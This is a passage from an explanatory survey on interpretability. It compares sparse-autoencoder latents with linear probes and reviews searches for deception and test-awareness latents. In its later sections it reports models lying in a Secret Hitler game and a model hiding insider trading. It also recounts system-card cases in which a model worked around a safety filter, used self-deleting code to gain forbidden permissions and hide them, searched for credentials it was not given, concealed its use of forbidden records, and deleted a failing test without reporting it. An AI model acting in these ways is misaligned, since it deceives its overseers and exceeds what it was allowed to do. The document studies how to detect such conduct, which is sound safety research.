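Outside artificial tests, a linear probe is often the best available check on a failed search. If a probe detects the concept and no latent does, the activations contain information about the concept. The dictionary may have missed a feature the model has, but a probe can also succeed when the model has no feature for the concept.

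### What a probe can use and a latent can't

The encoder computes every latent from the activation, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason to expect worse concept detection from latents. For a probe with weights w, the reading splits exactly into two parts:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e, where w·x̂ = w·b + Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ)

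The latents supply the first part, apart from a constant, and w·e comes from the reconstruction error e.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) calculated this split for a published probe on Qwen3-8B that distinguishes correct code from code that passes the visible tests with hard-coded answers. The probe's margin was 3.84 on the full activations, of which the reconstruction supplied 1.00 and the error 2.84, or 74%. Removing the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe's output changed 33% of its predictions on the reconstructions but only 2% on the full activations. Even a perfect search of this dictionary would have missed most of the signal the probe used. A new probe trained on the reconstructions might have recovered some of the loss by using different weights.

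The information argument is about the best possible classifiers, and a linear probe is only one kind of classifier. An encoder's activation function is nonlinear, so a few latents can sometimes separate texts that no linear probe on the activation can separate, such as the rude texts in the earlier hostility example.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that this limit on linear probes could matter in practice. Suppose a model represents a million concepts as directions, with 100 active at once. By their estimate, a nonlinear method could recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical activation has around 4,000 dimensions, so a linear probe could miss a concept that a good enough dictionary would reveal. But current dictionaries don't seem to have this advantage. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, classifiers using latents averaged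 92.2% accuracy, the same as probes on the activations.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well linear probes and sparse autoencoders detect whether a user is asking for help with something harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on new kinds of prompt, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

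The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts of the same kind, and 3,850 test prompts from other collections. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked only for an innocuous operation on it. The test set used jailbreaks and operations that didn't appear in training.

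The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the test prompts. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training prompts. Groups of about five or more latents largely closed the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training prompts. These larger groups also did nearly perfectly on the validation prompts, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the test prompts, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

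The researchers suspected that the original Gemma Scope dictionaries had been trained on too little real conversation. The training activations came from the chat model, but the text was general text formatted as user messages. Further training on actual chats improved the best single latent and closed about half the gap to the linear probe, which fits the refusal study's finding that training text matters. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the dictionary's training text made no clear difference. Adding relevant text therefore doesn't always help, although the researchers warn that their measurements were noisy.

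To find out whether the dictionaries had discarded relevant information, they also trained linear probes on the reconstructions. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than probes trained on the full activations.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Validation prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

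On familiar prompts, the reconstructions contained almost everything a probe needed, but a single latent still failed, mainly because the information was spread over several latents. On new prompts, the reconstruction error mattered too. If the drop is in AUROC, like the scores above, a probe on the original reconstructions misranked about 1 in 20 pairs of test prompts, compared with at most 1 in 1,000 for a probe on the activations. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed this loss.

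The researchers suggest four possible explanations for the latents' poor performance:

- **The concept may not be simple for the model.** Even a perfect dictionary might have no small group of latents that matches the labels for harmful intent.
- **The latents may be distorted.** The model may use a few simple concepts that the dictionary has learned only in a mixed or incomplete form.
- **Some directions may be missing.** The classifier then has to approximate them with whatever latents exist.
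- **Accidental patterns may have latents too.** Limiting a classifier to a few latents doesn't help if some of the best-scoring ones represent quirks of the training prompts.

The researchers guess that several of these explanations are true. Distorted or missing latents would be faults in the dictionary, which better training might fix. If the model has no simple concept of harmful intent, an accurate dictionary could still be of little use for detecting it. The researchers had already removed many accidental patterns from their data, often after noticing them in the latents. For example, one high-scoring latent responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions.

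After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They also became less sure that even an ideal dictionary should beat a linear probe on new data. The comparison is good evidence that a probe was the better detector of harmful intent in this model, but it doesn't show that the model has a harmful-intent feature.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

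A result for one concept could be an exception. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They tested Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their latent classifiers mostly used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples.

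The researchers compared these classifiers with five methods applied directly to the activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on the main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour method, a method based on decision trees, and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its score on separate test data. They then checked whether adding latent classifiers to the options improved that score. Choosing on validation data kept them from reporting whichever of many dictionaries happened to do best on the test.

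With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Since a probe trained on plenty of good data is hard to improve on, the researchers also tested four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples made up 5–95% of the data |
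| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels were flipped |
| New kinds of text | Eight tasks had altered test texts, such as translations |

Adding latents did not meaningfully improve results on average when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. For the other two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one latent classifier directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both.

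A latent that responded to the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire at all on the French phrase. A researcher who tested it only in English would have accepted it as a latent for the concept, but might have found nothing by searching with French examples.

The comparison also depends heavily on how strong the probes are. Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for latents when they used each latent's highest value across the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which latents performed best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the probes in that comparison still used only the last token. Adding probes that learned which tokens to use reduced the latents' share to 8.7%.

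These percentages are not miss rates, because a group of 128 latents can detect a concept well and still score slightly below a probe. Many of the tasks also concern properties for which a model may have no separate feature. The study does show that linear probes often outperform latents, so a gap between them doesn't by itself suggest that something unusual is missing from the dictionary.

A probe's score can also be misleading if the labels are wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to respond to bad grammar but had an AUROC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences labelled as correct. The researchers had three language models relabel 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. Where the labels differed, the latent agreed with the new ones considerably more often than logistic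 regression did. Someone relying on the original labels might have rejected a good latent.

### Does the comparison change on new data?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information available. Questions can be unanswerable in very different ways. A passage may omit the date a question asks for, an equation may contain an unknown variable, or a question may ask the age of a person nobody has heard of.

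The researchers searched Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for ones that predicted whether a question was answerable, using 2,000 examples based on text passages. At layer 31, the best latents were about 80% accurate on similar questions, while a linear probe was about 90% accurate. Results varied a lot on other kinds of questions. Some latents matched the probe on a different set of passages, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly.

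Layer 20 contained good latents for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on passages had selected different ones. Combining more latents improved accuracy on passages but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere. Heindrich and colleagues blame the usual search procedure because it missed useful latents in the dictionary. Another possibility is that the model has several narrower features, such as one for unfamiliar names, and no general feature for answerability. The linear probe's uneven results also fit that explanation.

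In most of the recent comparisons, probes have an advantage on known concepts. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a model of particle-physics data instead of text. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that concept. The probe was trained on labels and could combine all 256 dimensions of the representation.

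*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) introduced an autoencoder that transforms the activations before choosing latents. On 36 tasks from SAEBench, it beat the existing dictionaries it was tested against, but on the 113 datasets it improved only marginally on most of them. The paper also reports better results than "dense activations", but that baseline used at most 32 individual numbers from the activation, chosen because they differed most between classes. An ordinary linear probe uses every number, so this comparison doesn't show that the new latents would beat one.

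Classifiers do work better with latents than with raw activations in some settings. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. To protect users' privacy, the developers trained the classifiers only on synthetic messages. On real messages, classifiers using latents from Llama 3.1 8B found personal information more reliably than classifiers using the activations directly, and Rakuten deployed the latent-based ones.

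Goodfire suggests that its results may differ from earlier studies because the change from synthetic to real messages was larger, many messages were in Japanese, and the task was to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The dictionary was also relatively small, with 32,768 latents, which may have reduced feature splitting. The activation probes did better on English-only data. These results come from an interpretability company and cover only one task, but they are a useful counterexample to the idea that latents always generalise worse.

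*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also favours latents over raw activations when computing power is limited while the model runs. Neither this result nor Goodfire's shows that a single latent represents the concept. Goodfire's best classifier was a random forest, which can use many latents at once.

### Could the probe be combining other features?

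Proponents of sparse autoencoders can accept all of these results and still say that a dictionary describes the model correctly. The probe may be combining features that the model keeps separate, as in the earlier example of French contracts.

Suppose a model has 20 separate features for different harmful topics, with perpendicular directions f₁ to f₂₀. Every harmful prompt activates exactly one of them with strength 1, all topics are equally common, and harmless prompts activate none. A probe can add up all the readings:

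w·x = f₁·x + f₂·x + … + f₂₀·x

This is 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one, so the probe is perfect. A perfect dictionary would have 20 topic latents and none for harmful intent. A classifier with k of these latents would detect a share k/20 of the harmful prompts and could only guess about the rest, so its AUROC would be

k/20 + ½(1 − k/20) = 0.5 + k/40

The best single latent would score 0.525, and five together would score 0.625. The probe would have found readable information, and the search would have correctly found no single latent for harmful intent.

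The real dictionaries did much better than this with five latents, so 20 equally important topics is a poor description of Gemma 2. The concept could still have fewer, overlapping components. The model's concept may also differ slightly from the one in the labels. If the model treats a violent scene in a novel as harmful and the labelers don't, a probe will learn the labelers' version, while a good latent would represent the model's.

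Critics can reply that the probe also worked on new prompts. In the example, a harmful prompt on a 21st topic would give a reading of zero, because its direction is perpendicular to the other 20. A probe that had only combined known topics would miss it. Now suppose that every topic's direction instead includes a shared component h:

fᵢ = 0.5h + 0.87tᵢ

Here h and all the topic-specific directions tᵢ are perpendicular and have length one. The probe with the smallest weights that gives a reading of 1 for all 20 training topics gives about 0.87 for a new topic, because it relies mainly on h, so it would generalise well. A dictionary might still have only topic latents, each containing some of h, just as narrow punctuation latents can each contain the general punctuation direction. In that case, h would be real and the searcher would have missed it.

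The near-perfect test score in the DeepMind study is therefore evidence for a shared harmful-intent direction, but it isn't conclusive. The new jailbreaks tested whether the probe could ignore unfamiliar wording around a request. But the requests themselves may have covered many of the same topics as the training prompts, in which case a probe that combined topic features could also have scored well. A stronger test would leave entire topics out of training.

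Many probes also generalise poorly. The answerability probe did badly on celebrities, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors of false or invented statements failed on new data. A probe that works only on texts like its training examples gives much weaker evidence of a general concept.

A difference in performance also can't show whether the autoencoder is at fault. Probes beat latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, where every feature is a direction and the autoencoders were at fault, and in the example with perpendicular topics, where the dictionary is perfect.

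### Control labels and causal tests

A linear probe on a large activation can fit almost any labels. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit nearly any two-class labeling of somewhat fewer than 2d points in general position. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a probe could probably have fitted random labels for all 4,046 training prompts. The perfect training score in the DeepMind study is therefore weak evidence that the probe found the concept, and the scores on new prompts are a better test.

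A probe can score well even on new examples by memorising which words go with which labels, if the same words recur. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same throughout the data, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If the probe does almost as well as on the real concept, the original score may reflect what the probe can learn more than how the model organises its information. A much lower score on the control task rules out that explanation, but the probe may still be combining separate features.

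Korznikov and colleagues found that when classifiers could use five latents, partly random dictionaries scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. A group of latents that detects a concept is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary learned the concept during training. Searches for groups of latents also need a control, such as the same search in a random dictionary, to show how much difference training made.

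Causal tests check whether the model's behaviour depends on the information a probe uses. Elazar and colleagues introduced one such test, amnesic probing, in 2021. They removed that information and measured how the model's output changed. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correspond to how important the information is for the model's task.

The example with 20 topics shows why removing a direction can help distinguish a shared feature from a combination. If the topic directions are perpendicular, removing the probe's direction from an activation removes only 1/20 of the active topic feature, so the model can still use the other 95%. If the model relies on a shared direction h, removing h removes everything it was using. A large effect is therefore evidence for a shared direction, though a small change to the activation could also have a large effect on the rest of the model.

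Tiwari and colleagues ran such a test on a probe for whether a statement is true. They told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when labelling factual statements as true or false. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction changed 18% of the model's answers, so the direction influenced the model's behaviour.

They then removed groups of 16 latents from a dictionary of 16,384, choosing each group in a different way.

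| How the researchers chose the 16 latents | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, using directions and latent values | 17.6% |
| High rank for both similarity to the probe and estimated effect on the answer | 12.1% |
| Similarity to the probe's direction alone | 6.1% |
| Random choice | 0.8% |

Removing the best group of 16 latents changed about as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, so those latents seem to cover most of its effect. Only three of them were among the 16 latents most similar in direction to the probe. Someone who searched by direction alone could have concluded that the dictionary contained little of what the model used.

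The experiment shows that a concept can affect behaviour, and a small group of latents can capture it, even when no single latent clearly represents it. It doesn't show that these latents represent truth in general, because they may partly control which of two words the model says. In a separate count with the second group in the table, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false", only four changed the other way, and the model didn't become more accurate. The result also comes from one layer of one model.

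### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues use their distinction between known and unknown concepts to explain why sparse autoencoders do poorly in some work and well in other work. They have done poorly at detecting concepts, steering models and making a model forget a subject, tasks where labels or a simple prompt often work well without a dictionary. They have done well when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for and needs a long list of candidates.

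In one of their examples, researchers trained an autoencoder on representations of news headlines, selected latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and turned those latents' labels into hypotheses. These hypotheses were more often statistically significant than ones from several other methods. In another example, a language model was writing a rhyming couplet, and a latent-like unit for "rabbit" was active after the first line, well before the model wrote that word at the end of the second. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point.

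Researchers can use unreliable latents to discover concepts because they can check a proposed concept afterwards. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers, they can label which headlines are about protests and test the idea without using the latent again. Any protest headlines the latent missed matter little for this purpose, but they would be failures if it were used as a detector.

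The DeepMind researchers' question-mark latent and the latent that exposed wrong grammar labels both fit this view. Kantamneni's group says in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that its most promising results came from using latents to find accidental patterns and problems in datasets. Simpler methods eventually found similar problems, but existing tools for browsing latents made the work much easier.

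Peng and colleagues don't rule out success with known concepts, and Goodfire's system is one example. Such successes show that some of the listed concepts are useful, but not that the list is complete, so they don't make a search that finds no latent for harmful intent more convincing.

### Interpreting the combinations

The results of a probe and a search are more informative together than separately. The table applies when the researcher tested both on new examples and used the same layer and tokens for both.

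| Linear probe | Latents | What the results support | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | One succeeds | The information is readable, and the dictionary has a good candidate for a stored feature | Change the latent and check the model's behaviour |
| Succeeds | Only a group succeeds | The information is readable, but the dictionary may have split the concept or the model may store only its ingredients | Leave whole subtypes out of training, then remove the probe's direction |
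| Succeeds | None succeed, even in groups | The information is readable, but the dictionary lost it or spread it over too many latents | Train a probe on the reconstructions |
| Fails | One or more succeed | The labels may be poor, the concept may need a nonlinear detector, or the match may be luck | Check the labels and repeat the search on new data |
| Fails | None succeed | The information may be absent, or the examples, layer or methods may be unsuitable | Try a nonlinear probe, other layers and a concept the model is known to have |

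When only the probe succeeds, the researcher can train a second probe on the reconstructions. If that probe fails, the missing information is probably in the reconstruction error, and the researcher needs a different dictionary. If it succeeds, the latents together contain the information, and the researcher can look for a larger group of them. Neither outcome shows whether the model represents the concept as a single thing.

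## Have searches for deception found anything?

Researchers have found many latents labelled as deception, secrecy or manipulation, and a few have fired while a model was hiding something. But "deception" can refer to three things that often occur separately: a model processing text about deception, having information that a statement is false, or trying to make someone believe something untrue.

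| What the model does | Text about deception | Knows a statement is false | Deceives someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a novel about a con artist | Yes | No | No |
| Marks "Paris is in Germany" as false | No | Yes | No |
| Claims to be on the other players' team when it isn't | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports success but leaves out that it deleted a failing test | No | No | Yes |
| Gives a wrong date by mistake | No | No | No |

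Ordinary text has many examples of people lying to one another, so a dictionary trained on it should easily learn latents for text about deception. But such text has few examples of a language model deceiving its user, and those latents won't necessarily fire when a model does so.

### Secrecy and betrayal in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and "treacherous turns", in which someone betrays others after gaining the upper hand. The texts that activated these latents most strongly included film dialogue about revenge and complaints about companies that add advertisements once they dominate a market. The dictionaries' training text didn't include conversations in the format Claude uses with users. These examples therefore show that the latents respond to text about deception, but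 not that they fire when Claude deceives.

Some of the latents can change what Claude does. When the researchers held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. The latent was never that strong in normal use, so this doesn't show that it is involved when Claude lies unprompted. The researchers made a similar point about a latent for hatred, which led Claude to produce racist text when set to 20 times its maximum. They warned against reading much into the existence of such latents and called for research into when they activate.

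"Scaling Monosemanticity" also examined one untruthful answer directly. When asked to forget a word, Claude claimed it had, though its architecture doesn't allow this. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was among those active just before the answer. Raising it to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Strengthening a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

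A search of the labels for "deception" would have missed the conflict latent. The researchers found it by looking at which latents were active during the untruthful answer. This was a single prompt, though, and the latent may have fired because the request was impossible to satisfy, not because Claude was knowingly lying.

### The Secret Agenda

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether deception latents fire during lies. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler into a text game for five players in two teams. The model secretly leads the smaller team, which wins at once if the players elect the model president. The prompt contains a script of five completed rounds and the start of a sixth, in which the model is a candidate and two players ask it directly which team it is on. The prompt also includes a rule against lying, a statement that nobody enforces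 the rule, and an instruction to play ruthlessly to win. An answer counts as a lie if the model claims to belong to the other team.

All 38 models tested lied at least once. Each model had between two and 30 trials, and Grok 3 lied in only two of ten. Models also lied when the teams had neutral names, such as snails and slugs.

The researchers then looked inside Gemma 2, using a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. They searched the labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Four of the latents they found were silent during most of the lies:

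- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues concluded that labelled latents fail to capture strategic dishonesty.

The labels could still be correct. "Misinformation in news contexts" describes a kind of text that doesn't include a speech beginning "I am a Liberal". But the full prompt introduces the game as one of deception, so a latent for that topic ought to fire somewhere in it. The researchers don't report which tokens they checked or how often each latent fired. An appendix describes two of the four silent latents as "consistently flagged", but it isn't clear whether this means that the keyword search found them or that they fired on the lies.

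They also examined reports from an earlier study in which a simulated stock trader hid its use of inside information, and the latents were mostly inactive there too. But GPT-4 had played the trader in that study, so Gemma was reading another model's lie. This test therefore can't show what happens inside Gemma when it lies.

### Trying to switch the lying off

In a second experiment, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and a dashboard from Goodfire, on which −1 fully suppresses a latent and +1 maximises it. They tried more than 100 latents, chosen by hand for labels related to deception, scheming, identity and similar subjects. Suppressing the deception latents one at a time didn't stop the model from lying. It lied with the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to −1 and also with it set to +1. By contrast, suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from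 mentioning bananas.

There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the output much less coherent. Maximising a latent labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Maximising one labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly, although no latent with a deception label could reliably prevent lying.

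Suppressing a latent that is already inactive during a lie should make little difference. The researchers checked which latents fired in Gemma but changed latents in Llama, so we can't tell whether the suppressed ones were active. The banana test is also a weak comparison, because it shows that the dashboard can remove a topic from the text, whereas stopping a lie requires changing the model's strategy. A better comparison would be another strategy, such as flattering the other players, that changing a known latent can stop.

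### The insider-trading comparison

The researchers had more success with a different method. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts offering an opportunity for insider trading, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found a trade without making it, or did neither, which they counted as a refusal. They ranked latents by the difference between their average values on trades and refusals, without using the latents' labels. In two-dimensional plots, the latent values for trades and refusals formed clearly separate clusters. The researchers repeated this with dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model.

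DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that unlabelled latents can succeed where labelled ones fail. That may be true, as *AxBench* found for other concepts, but this comparison can't establish it because the two tests used different tasks and different measures of success. The groups also differ in whether the model traded, not in whether it deceived anyone. In the smaller model, the latents that best separated the groups included ones labelled "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". An order contains a quantity and a command to trade, so these latents may simply detect the order. The researchers also don't report accuracy on new prompts.

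The paper describes its findings as preliminary. It acknowledges that the study had no computing budget, that most models had too few trials for statistical conclusions, and that the instruction to win at all costs encourages lying. A model might also treat the exercise as a game in which bluffing is expected. The most relevant latents could then be about bluffing or role-play, and the keyword search would have missed them.

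An online post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, comes closer to the comparison that *The Secret Agenda* lacks. It studies a model that Anthropic trained to be deceptive, using a public dictionary to compare responses in which the model concealed something with responses in which it confessed. Forty-three latents differed significantly between the two sets, even after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold for significance in proportion to the number of latents tested. The result also held on separately released data.

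The difference appeared only in the model's own responses and disappeared when the author combined values across whole conversations, so a search that pooled every token would have found nothing. Some of the 43 latents seemed to come from the deceptive training, while others reflected existing language patterns that the training had strengthened. Confessions and denials use different words, so a latent that distinguishes them does not necessarily represent the intention to deceive.

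### Probes on activations and on latents

Linear probes can search for deception without relying on labels for latents. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested several as detectors of strategic deception. One method adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the model's answer, fills in "No" as the reply, and reads the activations at that point. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that this method separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly.

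Moustafa, Feser and Mai got much worse results when they trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on others. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four sets of lies from an existing benchmark. For Gemma 2 27B, they trained the same probes on layer 31 activations and on the values of 131,072 Gemma Scope latents. The table shows AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe and for a second probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. The second probe reads the activations after the follow-up question.

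| What the model lies about | General probe, activations | General probe, latents | Same-set probe, activations | Same-set probe, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

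The general probes did about as well on latents as on activations, but mostly because they did badly on both. They scored close to chance on two sets and below chance on another. The same-set probes did much better, and almost equally well with either input, so the dictionary seems to have kept most of the information they used.

The improvement comes from the training examples, not the follow-up question. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on the general examples and applied it after the same question, it scored only 0.43–0.58 on activations and 0.41–0.56 on latents. Part of the improvement could reflect accidental patterns within each set, but the result still shows that a search for deception depends heavily on having the right examples.

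Scores below 0.5 mean that a probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In Mistral Small 3.1, the linear probe scored about 0.14 on lies denying hazardous knowledge, so reversing its output would have given 0.86. The activations consistently differed between these lies and honest answers, but in the opposite direction from the one the probe had learned. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from direct fabrications. The probe may instead have learned a feature of style, such as how detailed an answer is, that happens to go with lies in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

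Training on a broader mixture of lies didn't solve the problem. The researchers also trained Mistral probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone. The best training set varied with the test set and the layer, but it was never the mixture of all three. They didn't test for statistical significance. Their classifiers could also combine all the latents, so the scores can't show whether any single latent represents deception.

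### Deception latents in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests they ran on it. Anthropic's recent cards report searches for latents related to deception and to a model's awareness that it is being tested.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a "fraud/deception" latent. The examples that activated it most strongly were mostly about scams, often by people using a false identity. But it also fired when users asked the model to play a human character, including in harmless practice for call-centre staff, so using it as a lie detector would produce many false alarms. Anthropic suggested that the model might have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, but couldn't rule out that the model represented it as deceptive. Or the latent might respond to assumed identities in general, in which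 case its label is too narrow.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) built a monitoring system intended to separate text about deception from the model's own conduct. An automated process created pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. The system then flagged transcripts from the model's training in which a latent's highest value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

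This filtering is important because even a strict threshold produces many false alarms when a system monitors many latents. If 50 latents each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts independently, together they flag

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Some of Anthropic's examples are the best evidence so far that latents can fire on an act of concealment. In one, a safety filter blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, so the model planned to work around the filter by leaving a place for the user to add the setting later. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote this plan, although the text didn't mention concealment or evasion.

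In another example, an early version of the model used self-deleting code to give itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have. The model wrote that deleting the code would keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions fired as it wrote and ran the code.

These selected cases show that a search for deception can succeed, but Anthropic doesn't report how often a model concealed something while none of the relevant latents activated.

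Anthropic's experiments suggest another reason why changing a latent might fail to reveal its role. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Suppressing a latent for unsafe code made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, but strengthening the latent also made it search less, because it began to refuse. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it less common. *The Secret Agenda* reports results mainly at the two ends of the scale, where effects like this could be hard to interpret.

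### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so developers also search for this awareness. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers looked for latents that became more active during training on scenarios offering the model a chance to misbehave. They selected four, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety", and later added others, including "living in a simulation or dream". None of these labels mentions an AI evaluation, so a keyword search for that concept could have missed them all.

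In more than 80% of its responses to 100 such scenarios, the final model said it was probably being tested, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed each latent, as well as several directions they had computed from contrasting prompts. Each change made the model mention testing less often, and some raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random latents had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and never caused misbehaviour.

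The latents were much less useful for predicting behaviour. On an earlier version of the model, the four original latents only weakly distinguished good responses from bad ones when the model hadn't mentioned a test. Anthropic concluded that these latents explain a small part of the variation. A search can therefore find latents that influence a behaviour but miss most of what determines it.

### How Anthropic interprets silence

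The Mythos Preview card contains two cases in which a search found no relevant latent, and Anthropic interpreted them in opposite ways.

In one case, the model was told not to read certain database records, but its overly broad query returned the answer to its task. It used the answer without disclosing this and widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Latents for cheating fired after the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion fired during the cover-up. No worrying latents fired while the model wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the query was an accident.

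In the other case, the model deleted a test that its changes had broken and didn't report the deletion. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, although the model under study never wrote about being graded. A search of the dictionary found latents for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Here Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

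Both interpretations are reasonable because the supporting evidence differs. In the database case, latents for cheating and suspicion fired later in the same transcript, so the dictionary had them and they worked in that setting. In the deleted-test case, Anthropic knew of no working latent for grader awareness, and another method had found signs of the concept. But that method can invent details, and the prompt mentioned rewards, so the evidence for a hidden thought about grading is not conclusive.

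In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic worded another negative result more cautiously, writing that a preliminary investigation "finds no evidence of sandbagging on certain biology evaluations". Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers suppressed directions for test awareness and refusal, and the model's scores didn't change significantly. This is evidence against sandbagging that depends on those directions, but the model could underperform in some other way. Anthropic also acknowledged that its separate review of transcripts would probably miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentioned.

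### Which explanation fits each failure?

These failures have different likely causes.

| Failed search or test | Most likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Silent deception latents in *The Secret Agenda* | The search looked for text about deception and missed latents for the act | Whether the dictionary has such latents |
| Failure to stop lying by changing over 100 latents | Unclear | Whether the latents were active during the lies |
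| General probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* | The training examples didn't match the lies in the test | Whether the different kinds of lie share a feature |
| No latent for grader awareness in Mythos Preview | The dictionary lacks the latent | Whether the verbaliser's descriptions were accurate |
| No sign of sandbagging in Opus 4.5 | The model may not have been sandbagging | Whether it could do so without using the directions tested |

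In *The Secret Agenda*, the model clearly had the information it needed to lie, but it may not have needed a feature for deception. It could have combined its secret role, the goal of winning and the answer the other players wanted to hear. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for lying. To distinguish this from a dictionary that missed an existing deception feature, researchers could compare lies with honest answers in the same game, then check whether the latents that differ also fire on lies in unrelated settings.

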